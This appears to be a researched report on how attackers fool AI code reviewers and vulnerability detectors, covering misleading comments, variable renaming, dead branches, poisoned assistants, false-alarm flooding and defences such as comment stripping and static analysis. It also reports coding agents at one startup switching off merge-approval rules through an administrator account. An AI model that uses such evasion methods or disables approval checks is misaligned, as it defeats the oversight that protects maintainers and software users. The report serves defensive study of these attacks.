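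An assistant could avoid most failed installations by checking that a package exists before recommending it. But this check doesn't protect users once an attacker has registered the name, because the malicious package does exist.

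## How does one deceived tool affect the software supply chain?

If a deceived tool misses a flaw in one project, the flaw can reach thousands of others that depend on that project. The amount of harm depends on which checks follow the tool, how many projects rely on the same model, and whether the attacker's code runs immediately or after a delay.

### From a merged change to other people's machines

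Suppose a change reviewer misses the path traversal in the file library, and a maintainer merges the change. The flaw starts to spread when the maintainer publishes a new version to npm. Many JavaScript projects accept any compatible newer version of a library, so their next fresh installation includes the flaw. Projects that record exact versions in a lock file keep the old version until someone updates the file.

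If 50 packages use the library directly and 20 different projects use each of those packages, the flaw can reach

50 + 50 × 20 = 1,050

projects. The developers of the last 1,000 may never have heard of the library. Many of them will be safe anyway, because an attacker can exploit the flaw only where a program passes a visitor's text to the faulty function. The repair later has to travel the same path, and a lock file that holds the flawed version will delay it.

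A planted vulnerability does nothing until someone exploits it. It looks like an ordinary mistake, so it can remain for years, and the person who added it can call it an accident. Malicious code that runs on installation does harm immediately, on developers' machines and build servers. It can also steal publishing credentials and use them to spread to packages that don't depend on the infected one, as the June 2026 worms did.

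Fast discovery matters more for malicious code that runs during installation than for a planted vulnerability. If developers install a package 2,000 times an hour, removing it after 30 minutes limits the damage to about 1,000 installations, while removing it after a day allows 48,000. Removing a version with a planted vulnerability also stops new installations, but every existing copy remains open to attack until its owner updates.

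### When the model is the only check

The chance that a flaw gets released is

P(release) = P(model misses it) × P(all other checks miss it, if the model does).

Ordinary tests seldom include attacks, so the second factor depends mainly on human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI tools, and people took part in reviewing the other 16%. Some of the pull requests were never merged, and a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so the figures don't measure how much unread code entered the projects.

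Agent-written code was sometimes reviewed by people about as often as human-written code. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, people reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those written by people. But about 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on those written by people.

A project can also use AI review without letting the AI make the decision. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reported in March 2026 that Copilot performed more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that over 12,000 organisations ran it on every pull request. According to GitHub, the option to let Copilot's approval count became available only in September, as a public preview, so the March figures don't show how many projects now use that option.

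Two companies have published counts of approvals by AI systems:

- **Meta.** Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. A language model is one of several checks, and riskier changes go to people. For changes written by people, the system excludes open-source code.
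- **Bashi AI.** Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied his own three-person engineering team at this London startup. Over two weeks in October 2026, 71 of 263 merges (27%) rested only on an approval that a coding agent had submitted through his account.

Manji made some of those 71 decisions himself and left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which, so the share that agents decided alone is at most 27%. Neither company works like a typical open-source project, where an outsider can propose a change.

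Manji also describes a merge check that failed without any attack, because the script for merging changes recorded failed checks as passing. On other occasions, agents switched off the approval rule for individual merges, which they could do because their account had administrator rights. An attacker who controlled such an agent wouldn't need to deceive the reviewer.

### Many projects, one model

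Suppose 100 projects use 100 unrelated reviewers, and each reviewer has a 15% chance of missing a certain planted flaw. The attacker can expect to get the flaw into 15 projects. If all 100 projects use the same model and it always gives the same answer, the expected number is still 15, but the attacker has a 15% chance of getting the flaw into all 100 projects and an 85% chance of getting it into none.

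The attacker can remove that uncertainty by testing privately, revising the change until the shared tool passes it, and only then submitting it to the 100 projects. If the projects used unrelated reviewers, the attacker would have to repeat this work for each one. Real models vary between runs, which helps the defender a little. In the experiments by Alexopoulos and colleagues, after a description had fooled Claude Code once, it passed 76% of repeat reviews. At that rate, the attacker would succeed in about 76 projects, or fewer if differences in the projects' code and instructions affected the result.

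A shared model also has an advantage, because its maker can correct a weakness for every customer at once, but only after someone discovers it.

### When two reviewers miss the same flaws

A project can add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 15% of planted flaws and their misses are independent, both miss

0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%.

If the second reviewer catches only two thirds of what the first misses, both miss

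0.15 × 1/3 = 5%,

more than twice as many. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDual*, found that AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 planted flaws, and that another vendor's reviewer caught about two thirds of those a Claude reviewer missed.

Two reviewers can miss the same flaws without sharing a model or any training data, because some flaws are harder for everyone. Suppose a tenth of planted flaws are hard and each reviewer misses 65% of them, but only 9.4% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 15% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss

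0.1 × 0.65² + 0.9 × 0.094² ≈ 5%.

An attacker who has learned which flaws are hard to detect will submit only those, and 42% (0.65²) will get past both reviewers. The 5% figure is for a mixed set of flaws, so it understates the danger from such an attacker.

A second review by the same model may add almost nothing. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests on public GitHub projects between January 2024 and April 2026. AI reviewed 248,641 of them (8.8%), and in 84% of these cases the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. These figures don't show how often the same model did both jobs, since one product may run several models and different products may share one. The study also leaves open whether an AI author and an AI reviewer tend to overlook the same flaws.

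Having a second vendor's model review the code doesn't always help, either. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), AI agents fixed 12 old GitHub issues, and a model from another provider reviewed the fixes. In the 40 completed runs, the review and resulting corrections never changed whether the code passed a set of hidden tests. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 7%. The tests measured whether the code worked, so a review could have removed a security flaw without affecting the score.

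### Would AI review have stopped the xz backdoor?

The best-known recent attack on a shared library happened before AI review was common and used a backdoor in the older sense, a hidden way into a computer. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan contributed diligently to the compression library xz for over two years and became one of its maintainers. Jia Tan then hid code in xz's liblzma component that waited for secret commands at the start of a remote login.

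The harm depended on how other projects used the library. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified their remote-login program, which made it load liblzma. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* lists Arch Linux among the systems that distributed the compromised package, but Arch had not made that change, so its login program didn't load the library.

The engineer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor on 28 March 2024 while investigating slow logins. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that it had already reached some test versions of Linux and the openSUSE Tumbleweed distribution, but concludes that nobody had yet exploited it. If it had gone unnoticed for a few more weeks, it might have reached many more servers.

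An AI reviewer that read each proposed change would probably have missed the decisive step. According to a Red Hat advisory quoted by TechTarget, the macro that made the build include the malicious code was not in the project's Git repository, only in the archives that users downloaded. In a statement reproduced by Openwall (2024), the project's other maintainer, Lasse Collin, said that Jia Tan had created and signed those archives. A reviewer might have questioned the other parts of the backdoor, which were in the repository. But Jia Tan was a maintainer by then and could have dismissed the objection, or spent months finding a version that the reviewer accepted.

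A scanner that read the release archives would have had a better chance of catching the attack. Even a simple program without AI could have listed the files that were in the archive but not in the repository. Release archives normally contain many generated build files, however, so the list would have been long and mostly harmless, and a model might have helped to sort it. This is hard to test fairly now, because current models' training data probably includes accounts of the attack.

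### When a detector that can be fooled still helps

Most flaws are accidental, so they aren't designed to evade detectors. Codex Security found flaws in GnuTLS, and Socket's AI detection identified the Hades files. Both results helped protect users, even if a more careful attacker could have evaded the same tools. A scanner that catches only careless malware can still get it removed hours earlier, and it forces other attackers to spend time on evasion.

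The results from Meta are encouraging but hard to interpret. Engineers later reversed the changes that RADAR reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, though. Adams and colleagues illustrate their risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged changes would then have an incident rate

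(0.60 / 0.10) / (0.40 / 0.90) = 13.5

times lower than the flagged ones, before anyone had reviewed either group. Selection could therefore explain much of the difference. The study also measured accidents inside a company, which say little about outsiders who plant flaws.

Whether an evadable detector lowers the total risk depends on what happens to the other checks. Suppose human reviewers miss 40% of all flaws. A model misses 15% of accidental flaws, but 90% of planted ones because attackers adapt to it. If people and the model err independently, the shares of flaws that get through are:

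| Who reviews | Accidental flaws | Planted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 40% | 40% |
| People and the model | 6% | 36% |
| The model only | 15% | 90% |

Adding the model helps with both kinds of flaw, although only slightly with planted ones. In a project that receives 100 accidental flaws and 2 planted ones, replacing people with the model keeps out 25 more accidental flaws but lets in one more planted flaw. This raises the total risk if a planted flaw does more than 25 times as much harm as an accidental one, which is plausible because an attacker chooses a flaw for its usefulness and knows where it is.

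A project can lose the benefit even if it keeps all its reviewers. If reviewers relax because the model has already checked the code, and their miss rate rises from 40% to above 44%, more planted flaws get through than before (0.44 × 0.9 ≈ 0.40). Accidental flaws would still fall sharply, so the project's bug counts would improve while its defence against attackers got worse.

These rates are all invented, but human review does show signs of weakening. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled, AI review came to cover more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers reversed changes at about the same rate as before, which suggests that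 ordinary quality held up, but a planted vulnerability wouldn't affect that rate until someone found it.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports anecdotes of developers who simply approve a change when the AI reviewer has no real comments. GitHub says Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews. If an attacker makes Copilot miss the only flaw in a change, it also leaves no comment, so even a tool that is officially only advisory can effectively determine whether a change is approved.

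### Who must answer for a missed flaw?

In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act places the main duties on manufacturers, the companies that sell software or devices containing it. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

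| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within a month |

Suppose a company sells a storage device that uses the file library. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *CRA reporting obligations* that a manufacturer's duty to report begins when it learns that a vulnerability has been exploited, and that a customer's complaint or a press report can be enough. The company has no duty to report the path traversal merely because it exists or because an AI reviewer missed it. The duty to report exploitation continues after the company stops supporting the device.

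Malicious installation code may count as a severe incident, a category that TechTarget says includes malicious code entering a product or running in it. If such code ran on the device maker's build server and altered the product, the company would have to report the incident even if nobody had exploited a vulnerability in the device.

The open-source project itself has fewer obligations. The Act has a separate category, called stewards, for organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, they must also report severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for its development. An unpaid maintainer who merged the flaw would usually be neither a manufacturer nor a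 steward.

The vendor of the AI reviewer doesn't take over the device maker's duty either, since it didn't make the device. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers remain responsible for handling vulnerabilities in their products, and the Act's full technical rules follow in December 2027. Who pays for the damage depends on contracts and liability law, not on the reporting duties.

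Inside a company, it can be hard to tell who accepted the flawed change. At Bashi AI, 71 merges relied on an agent's submission, but GitHub's records named the technical lead as the approver.

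## What do these attacks do to developers' trust?

In surveys, most developers say they don't fully trust AI output, but in experiments many have still accepted insecure code from an assistant, usually because the code worked. An attacker can exploit developers who trust a tool too much, and could also gain by making developers abandon a tool that works.

### Calibrated trust

A developer's trust in a tool is calibrated if she relies on it as much as its reliability in the case at hand justifies. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) summarise older research on automation, which found that people over-trust, misuse or neglect machines when their reliance doesn't match what the machines can do.

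The same report can deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose 1% of the changes that outsiders send to the file library contain a serious flaw. A detector misses 10% of accidental flaws and gives 95% of sound changes a clean report. If all the flaws are accidents, the chance that a change with a clean report has a flaw is

0.01 × 0.10 / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.1%.

If attackers planted all the flaws and kept revising each change until the detector passed it, the probability that a flawed change passes rises from 0.10 to 1, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report stays at about 1%. A maintainer who skims changes after a clean report is being reasonable if flaws are accidental, but relying too much on the tool if attackers planted them.

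False alarms can cause the opposite error. In the earlier example of 10,000 changes, a detector caught 9 of 10 serious flaws and wrongly flagged about 500 sound changes. At ten minutes per report, reading them all would take about 85 hours, or more than nine hours for each real flaw. A team that stops reading the reports saves this time but releases nine flaws that the detector had found. The team relies on the detector too little if those flaws would do more harm than the saved time is worth.

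### Less secure code and more confidence

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, 85% of them students, security-related programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of each group that gave a fully secure answer on each of the five tasks the researchers scored.

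| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 14% |

The folder task tested for path traversal, the same flaw found in the file library. The assistant often wrote code that checked whether a path began with the permitted folder's name, but didn't work out where the path led. Such code opens the right files in an ordinary test.

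On every task, the participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. After adjusting for experience and security training, Perry and colleagues found that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer across all tasks, but the p-value was 0.056, slightly above the usual threshold. The paper also gives two figures for the share of the group without an assistant who wrote vulnerable code in the database task, 7% in the text and 21% in the table. The difference from the assistant group is statistically significant only with the 7% figure.

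Participants who trusted the assistant less tended to write more secure code. On the folder task, those with secure answers gave the assistant an average trust rating of 1.5, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers. But only four people in the assistant group solved this task securely, and knowledge of security could explain both their caution and their better code.

Another experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, found a smaller effect, with only 10% more security bugs when people wrote C code with an assistant, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their C task, so the effect may depend on the language and the kind of flaw.

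### Developers with a poisoned assistant

In Perry and colleagues' experiment, nobody had tampered with the assistant. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of tampering. The researchers recruited 30 professional developers with an average of ten years' experience, 12 of whom worked in cybersecurity. Ten used a generation tool, which writes a passage of code from a description, ten used a completion tool, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools so that it would suggest insecure code for the study's three tasks. They didn't tell participants about the poisoning or the study's real purpose.

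The next table shows how many participants' programs contained each flaw. The numbers in brackets show the share who introduced it by accepting the planted suggestion.

| Flaw | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
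| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The generation tool's users accepted planted code in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 13 of 40 for the completion tool's users. The four security specialists who used the generation tool did somewhat better than its other six users, accepting planted code in 11 of 16 cases compared with 22 of 24.

Some of these flaws would have occurred anyway. Nine in ten developers without a tool wrote an injectable database query, so poisoning didn't raise the total for that flaw. For the other flaws, the study can't separate the effect of poisoning from that of using an assistant, because no group had an assistant with a clean model.

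The developers mostly checked whether the code worked, and the planted code did. One user of the completion tool first chose a secure encryption mode, then ran into an unrelated error and, while trying to fix it, accepted the weak mode that the tool suggested. Another developer rejected the generation tool's code on two tasks because he doubted that the tool was reliable, but he would have used the code if he had known that it worked.

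The completion tool's better results don't show that its users were more careful. Most of them began by searching the web, and the tool made no suggestion when they pasted in a complete piece of code.

Both experiments used models much weaker than those of 2026, and neither tested coding agents. A current model may write secure code more often when nobody has tampered with it. But a better assistant could lead developers to check its code less, so we can't tell from these results whether the danger has grown or shrunk.

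### What developers say and what they do

Stack Overflow's annual developer survey ran from 29 May to 23 June in 2025, with 49,009 responses analysed (ADTmag, 2026). Of the developers surveyed, 33% said they trusted the accuracy of AI output, down from 43% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Trust was higher among frequent users, at 49% for people who used AI daily and 30% for those who used it weekly (Stack Overflow, 2026). Regular use may build trust, or people who trust the tools may use them more.

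The 2026 survey collected 30,903 valid responses between 23 June and 5 August. Libnanews' *Developers* reports that almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, while only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions. @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* reports that 78.7% said it is important or very important that AI tools show their sources.

These numbers don't show whether trust has risen since 2025, because the earlier figures measure trust in accuracy and the later ones measure trust under particular conditions. The question about use also changed, from "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" to "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?", according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey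 on Stack Overflow's site, blog or mailing list, so they may not represent developers in general.

A January 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, covered more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. Of these, 96% didn't fully trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it, according to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026). The other 52% may still check most of it. In JetBrains' 2026 survey of 28,945 developers, 58% said they needed to spend more time reviewing AI output, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*.

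These are all developers' own accounts of their trust and checking, and their behaviour can differ. Before their experiment, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, mostly students. About 51% said they trusted completion tools often or always, and 12% said they often trusted generation tools. Yet in the experiment, developers accepted far more planted code from the generation tool than from the completion tool. The survey and the experiment had different participants, so this doesn't prove that individuals act against their stated views.

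The reasons people gave help explain the gap. Most of those who distrusted the tools complained about bugs or code that didn't meet their needs, and only three mentioned security. In a follow-up, 91.9% of those who replied said they hadn't heard of poisoning attacks. Someone who doubts only whether the code works will trust it once it passes a test, and an attacker can easily make insecure code that passes.

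Data from real projects don't show that developers accept AI code without checking it. Rahman and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues' study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study in which developers accepted AI suggestions easily at first but eventually kept only 52% of them. The extra rounds and later deletions might reflect careful checking or just poorer code, and neither figure measures how many security flaws reviewers missed.

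### Does a clean report make reviewers less careful?

An attacker who gets a flaw past an AI reviewer may benefit further if the human reviewer then reads the change less closely. Experiments have measured how often attackers can obtain a clean report from the AI, but it is much less certain how that report affects human reviewers.

The closest evidence is a controlled study of expert developers, summarised in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). AI reviews redirected the developers' attention and led them to find more minor issues, but not more serious ones. The reviews also didn't save time or make the developers more confident. Because the finding is about AI reviews in general, it doesn't show that a clean report makes developers miss serious flaws.

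The rise in approvals without comment that He and colleagues found is also hard to interpret, because reviewers' workloads grew over the same period.

If AI reviews draw attention to minor issues, an attacker might not need a clean report to get a planted flaw past review. He could add clumsy names and a small, obvious bug to the same change, so that the AI reviewer lists them and the human reviewer spends her time getting them fixed. This is conjecture, but the attack would require only that the AI reviewer miss the planted flaw.

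There may also be a slower effect on reviewers' skills. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects practitioners' views and describes a concern that people who review less deeply will lose the skill. Others argue that AI assistance improves reviewers' skills. Both views are opinions rather than measurements.

### False alarms as an attack

An attacker can also try to make a detector report flaws that don't exist. In the toy detector from earlier, a harmless function with a variable called `input` and no unbounded copy scores 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. This gives a probability of 0.43, so the function passes. If the attacker adds an unused variable whose name also has a weight of 0.6, the score rises to 0.3 and the probability to 0.57, and the detector reports the harmless function as flawed.

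Suppose a project's detector produces ten false alarms and one correct report a month. An attacker who submits ten harmless functions that trigger false alarms lowers the share of correct reports from 1 in 11 to 1 in 21. The team might respond by raising the threshold, ignoring the reports or switching the detector off. If it switches the detector off, it loses protection against every later flaw, including accidental ones, whereas ordinary evasion hides one flaw at a time. The attacker risks little, because a person who reads the submitted functions will find no malicious code.

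The technical step has some experimental support. Li, Tang and colleagues' automatic edits nearly tripled one detector's false alarms, although the researchers weren't trying to cause them. The HogVul attack was designed to cause either false alarms or missed bugs. Both studies targeted older or smaller models, and an attacker would still need to find edits that work on the project's own detector.

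Teams might abandon a detector after an attacker deliberately floods them with false alarms, but this is conjecture. Their dislike of false positives makes it plausible but doesn't show that it would happen. The malicious packages that Koi and Cohen described were designed to avoid alarms, by getting either a clean verdict or none at all.

### What do maintainers owe honest contributors?

Growing suspicion of AI-written changes also affects people who mean no harm. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 code reviewers from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI. About 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant.

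The respondents didn't reject changes merely because AI had written them. They wanted a limited change, an explanation that fitted the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, answers to their questions and someone who would take responsibility for the code after the merge. When judging newcomers, they gave more weight to participation in the current review than to reputation alone. The reviewers were describing their own behaviour, and may treat contributors less evenly in practice.

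Some evidence suggests that occasional contributors are having a harder time. Rahman and colleagues cite Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than it would otherwise have been. If projects would have merged half of these contributors' changes, they now merge about 41%. The quality of the submissions may have fallen, so this doesn't prove that maintainers are treating honest people unfairly. But rejection can discourage people from contributing. In a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues, also cited there, about 30% of people whose changes weren't accepted said this had demotivated them or put them off contributing again.

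Maintainers, many of whom are unpaid, don't owe every stranger a full review. But they can reasonably be expected to publish their rules, apply them equally and give a short reason for a rejection, which takes less time than reviewing the code. Some projects have begun to write such rules. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

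A rule that contributors must disclose AI use is fair only if maintainers don't penalize those who admit it. Otherwise honest contributors are at a disadvantage, while an attacker can lie. Guessing AI use from the style of the code is worse, because a maintainer will sometimes accuse someone who wrote every line by hand.

Suspicion of AI-written code is also a poor defence against a patient attacker. Before planting the xz backdoor, Jia Tan would probably have met most of the conditions these reviewers described. Such conditions can help maintainers decide which changes to spend time on, but meeting them isn't evidence that a contributor is honest.

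## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

No defence tested so far stops an attacker who can choose among several ways to attack. Running the program and withholding credentials take more work to set up than cleaning the input or retraining the model, but they protect a project more reliably because neither depends on how a model processes text.

### Should a detector see comments?

Attackers can put false claims and optimised strings in comments, so one defence is to delete comments before the model reads the code. Sun and colleagues tested a program that removes comments and preprocessor lines from C and C++ functions. It completely stopped the three edits that hide a string in those places, but misleading variable names and dead branches still worked.

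How much stripping the code helps depends on the model. All five edits together hid 44% of GPT-5-mini's detections, while renaming alone hid 10.6% and the dead branch alone hid 17.6%. If those two edits work equally well on stripped code, together they would hide between 17.6% and 28.2%. By the same reasoning, the share of GPT-4o's detections hidden would fall from 87% to between 31% and 50%. CodeAstra would gain much less, because a dead branch alone hid 97.5% of its detections when the attacker optimised the string on that model.

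Sun and colleagues also found that stripping comments changed verdicts on code nobody had attacked, evidently because the models had been using comments as cues. Llama 3.1 detected 1,685 vulnerable functions instead of 1,552, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B detected 1,179 instead of 1,121. On harmless functions, false alarms fell from 36.2% to 29.8% for GPT-4o and from 70.0% to 63.4% for CodeAstra, and no model's rate rose by more than two percentage points. These are net changes, so stripping may have hidden some flaws while revealing others, but it did little overall harm on unattacked code.

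Thornton advises against stripping comments because it lowered a weaker model's detection rate. DeepSeek Chat found 93% of the flaws in samples with false comments and 89% after a program removed them, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 improved by three to four points. However, DeepSeek also found 89% in the versions that never had comments, so stripping only removed a small gain that the false comments had happened to produce. DeepSeek's 92% on samples with accurate comments is a better measure of how much accurate comments help, though those comments contained explicit warnings about the flaw.

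Cloudflare recommends removing comments automatically but reports no test of this. Alexopoulos and colleagues ran the best test on real projects, using the two review tools that their revised descriptions had got past. When they hid the description, the tools again rejected the change in 16 of 32 cases. When they also hid the commit messages and comments, the tools rejected 12 more. The tools still accepted the other four, which had passed from the start.

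The main drawback of removing comments is that the reviewer also loses true ones, and may raise more false alarms without them. Wu and Nita-Rotaru therefore tried defences that keep some comments. One warned the detector in its prompt to trust only the code. Another analysed the code separately without comments, then gave the detector this analysis along with the full text. The table shows how often revised comments still reversed a correct finding.

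| Detector | No defence | Warning in the prompt | Separate code-only analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul, a small model trained to find flaws | 97.4% | 93.9% | 49.6% |
| VulnLLM-R, another such model | 91.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Vul-RAG, which looks up similar known flaws | 95.5% | 42.3% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial, in which several agents debate | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.2% |

The warning did little for three of the four detectors. Some cited the warning but still accepted the false claim. A similar warning worked better against fixed comments in Thornton's study, where it cut newly missed flaws from 14 to 4. A warning is free, so it is worth including, but it mostly stops attackers who don't revise their text.

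The separate analysis worked only when later steps kept its result. In VulTrial, agents assigned to challenge earlier conclusions used the false comment to overturn that result.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru's most effective defence was a second language model that filters out any comment whose claim can't be checked against the visible code. Fewer than 3% of the attackers' best comments got through, but the attackers had written those comments for detectors without a filter. An attacker who revised comments against the filter might do better, since the filter is also a language model that reads the attacker's text.

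### Neutral names and large files

Removing comments doesn't stop attacks that rename variables. Cloudflare suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones such as `variable1`. In the toy detector, this would undo the attack on `greet`, because a neutral name has a weight of zero and leaves the probability at 0.71. The original name, `input`, gave a probability of 0.82, so the detector also loses a useful cue. The names of outside functions such as `strcpy` can't be replaced, because the model needs them to interpret the code.

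Removing a dead branch requires a different tool, a static analyser, which can delete code under a plainly false condition. But an attacker can write a condition that is always false yet hard to prove false.

The models in Cloudflare's experiment missed most malicious scripts over 3 MB. For large files, Cloudflare recommends sending the model the script's own code first and leaving out library code, licence text and other boilerplate. An attacker could then hide malicious code in an altered copy of a library, so the tool should leave out only files that exactly match an official release.

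Splitting the file into pieces avoids leaving anything out, but it multiplies the cost and the false alarms. A 3 MB script makes 30 pieces of 100 KB. If a harmless piece has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance for a whole harmless script is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

Splitting code can also hide malicious behaviour. One piece might read a password and another might send data to a server, and each could look harmless alone. Cloudflare didn't test neutral names, selective shortening or splitting as defences, so their benefit is unknown.

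### Why retraining closes one route and leaves another

A team with access to a model's weights can train the model on attacked code. Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on examples of all five edits, with each example labelled "vulnerable". They then searched for new strings that would fool the retrained model, as a determined attacker would.

| Edit | Attack success before retraining | After retraining |
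|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 43.5% | 89.6% |
| Comment | 42.0% | 0.2% |
| Unused macro | 65.5% | 16.9% |
| Skipped block | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Dead branch | 86.7% | 68.2% |
| Any of the five | 99.9% | 96.1% |

An attacker needs only one route to work, so the success rate for all five combined can't be lower than the rate for the most effective one. Retraining almost eliminated two routes, but renaming became twice as effective. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training made the model more sensitive to names. This is plausible because names appear throughout every function, so the model can't learn to disregard them as it can odd text in a comment or a skipped block. A model that gives comments less weight may rely more on names.

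Retraining also lowered the detection rate on unattacked code from 31.0% to 24.7%. Under attack, the original model would detect fewer than 1 in 1,000 vulnerable functions, and the retrained model would detect about 10. These results come from one small model and a short round of training, so a larger effort might do better. Risse and Böhme found the same weakness in older detectors, which became resistant mainly to the kind of edit they had been trained on.

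Voting is a defence that doesn't require retraining the model. Sun and colleagues made five copies of each function, renamed up to two variables at random in each copy, and took the majority of the model's verdicts. This lowered the success rate of renaming attacks from 43.5% to 34.6% on Llama 3.1, from 85.4% to 82.7% on CodeAstra and from 16.3% to 14.6% on StarCoder2. It also required five times as much computation.

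One likely reason for the small gain is that the attacker's name usually stays in most of the copies. Suppose a function has ten variables and two are renamed in each copy. The chance that the attacker's name is removed from any given copy is 20%, and the chance that it is removed from at least three of the five is only about 6%. Renaming every variable would remove it from all five.

### Adding a static analyser

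Static analysers ignore comments and variable names, so they fail in different ways from language models. Thornton ran static analysers first, then put their findings in the model's prompt and asked it to verify each one. The model then found 96.9% of the flaws and recovered 27 of 57 earlier misses (47%). This was the best result of the four defences tested, and it needed only one call to the model.

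The real improvement is probably smaller than these figures. Another of the four defences searched comments for suspicious phrases and warned the model about them. It recovered none of the 57 misses, yet its detection rate was 95.1%, above the 92.5% without any defence. It couldn't have raised the rate on the same samples without recovering any misses, so the tests with and without defences probably used different mixes of samples. The count of 57 is also hard to explain, since the four models tested would have fewer than 30 misses at the published detection rates.

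The samples favoured this method too, since static analysers could detect every flaw in them and the prompt often contained the answer. In a real project, an analyser would miss flaws that its rules don't cover and raise false alarms, which the study didn't measure. Still, many projects already run a static analyser, and passing its findings to the reviewer takes almost no extra work.

This works only if the tool parses code instead of searching it as text. CodeRabbit flagged a page template as possibly displaying text without making it safe, then searched the file for the function that should have been applied. Alexopoulos and colleagues had put matching text in a comment, so the search returned a match and CodeRabbit dropped a correct finding. A static analyser would have ignored the comment.

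### Evidence that text cannot forge

Running the program gives stronger evidence than any description of it. If a test requests a file outside the permitted folder and the file library returns it, the flaw is real, regardless of the comments in the code.

The odds calculation used earlier for false comments also applies to exploit tests. Suppose the odds that a function is vulnerable are 4 to 1 based on the code alone, and an exploit test succeeds on 60% of vulnerable functions and, mistakenly, on 0.1% of safe ones. A success multiplies the odds by 600, which makes the flaw almost certain. After a failure, which multiplies them by about 0.4, there is still a 62% chance that the function is vulnerable. If an attacker has chosen a flaw that the test can't trigger, the odds stay at about 4 to 1 after a failure.

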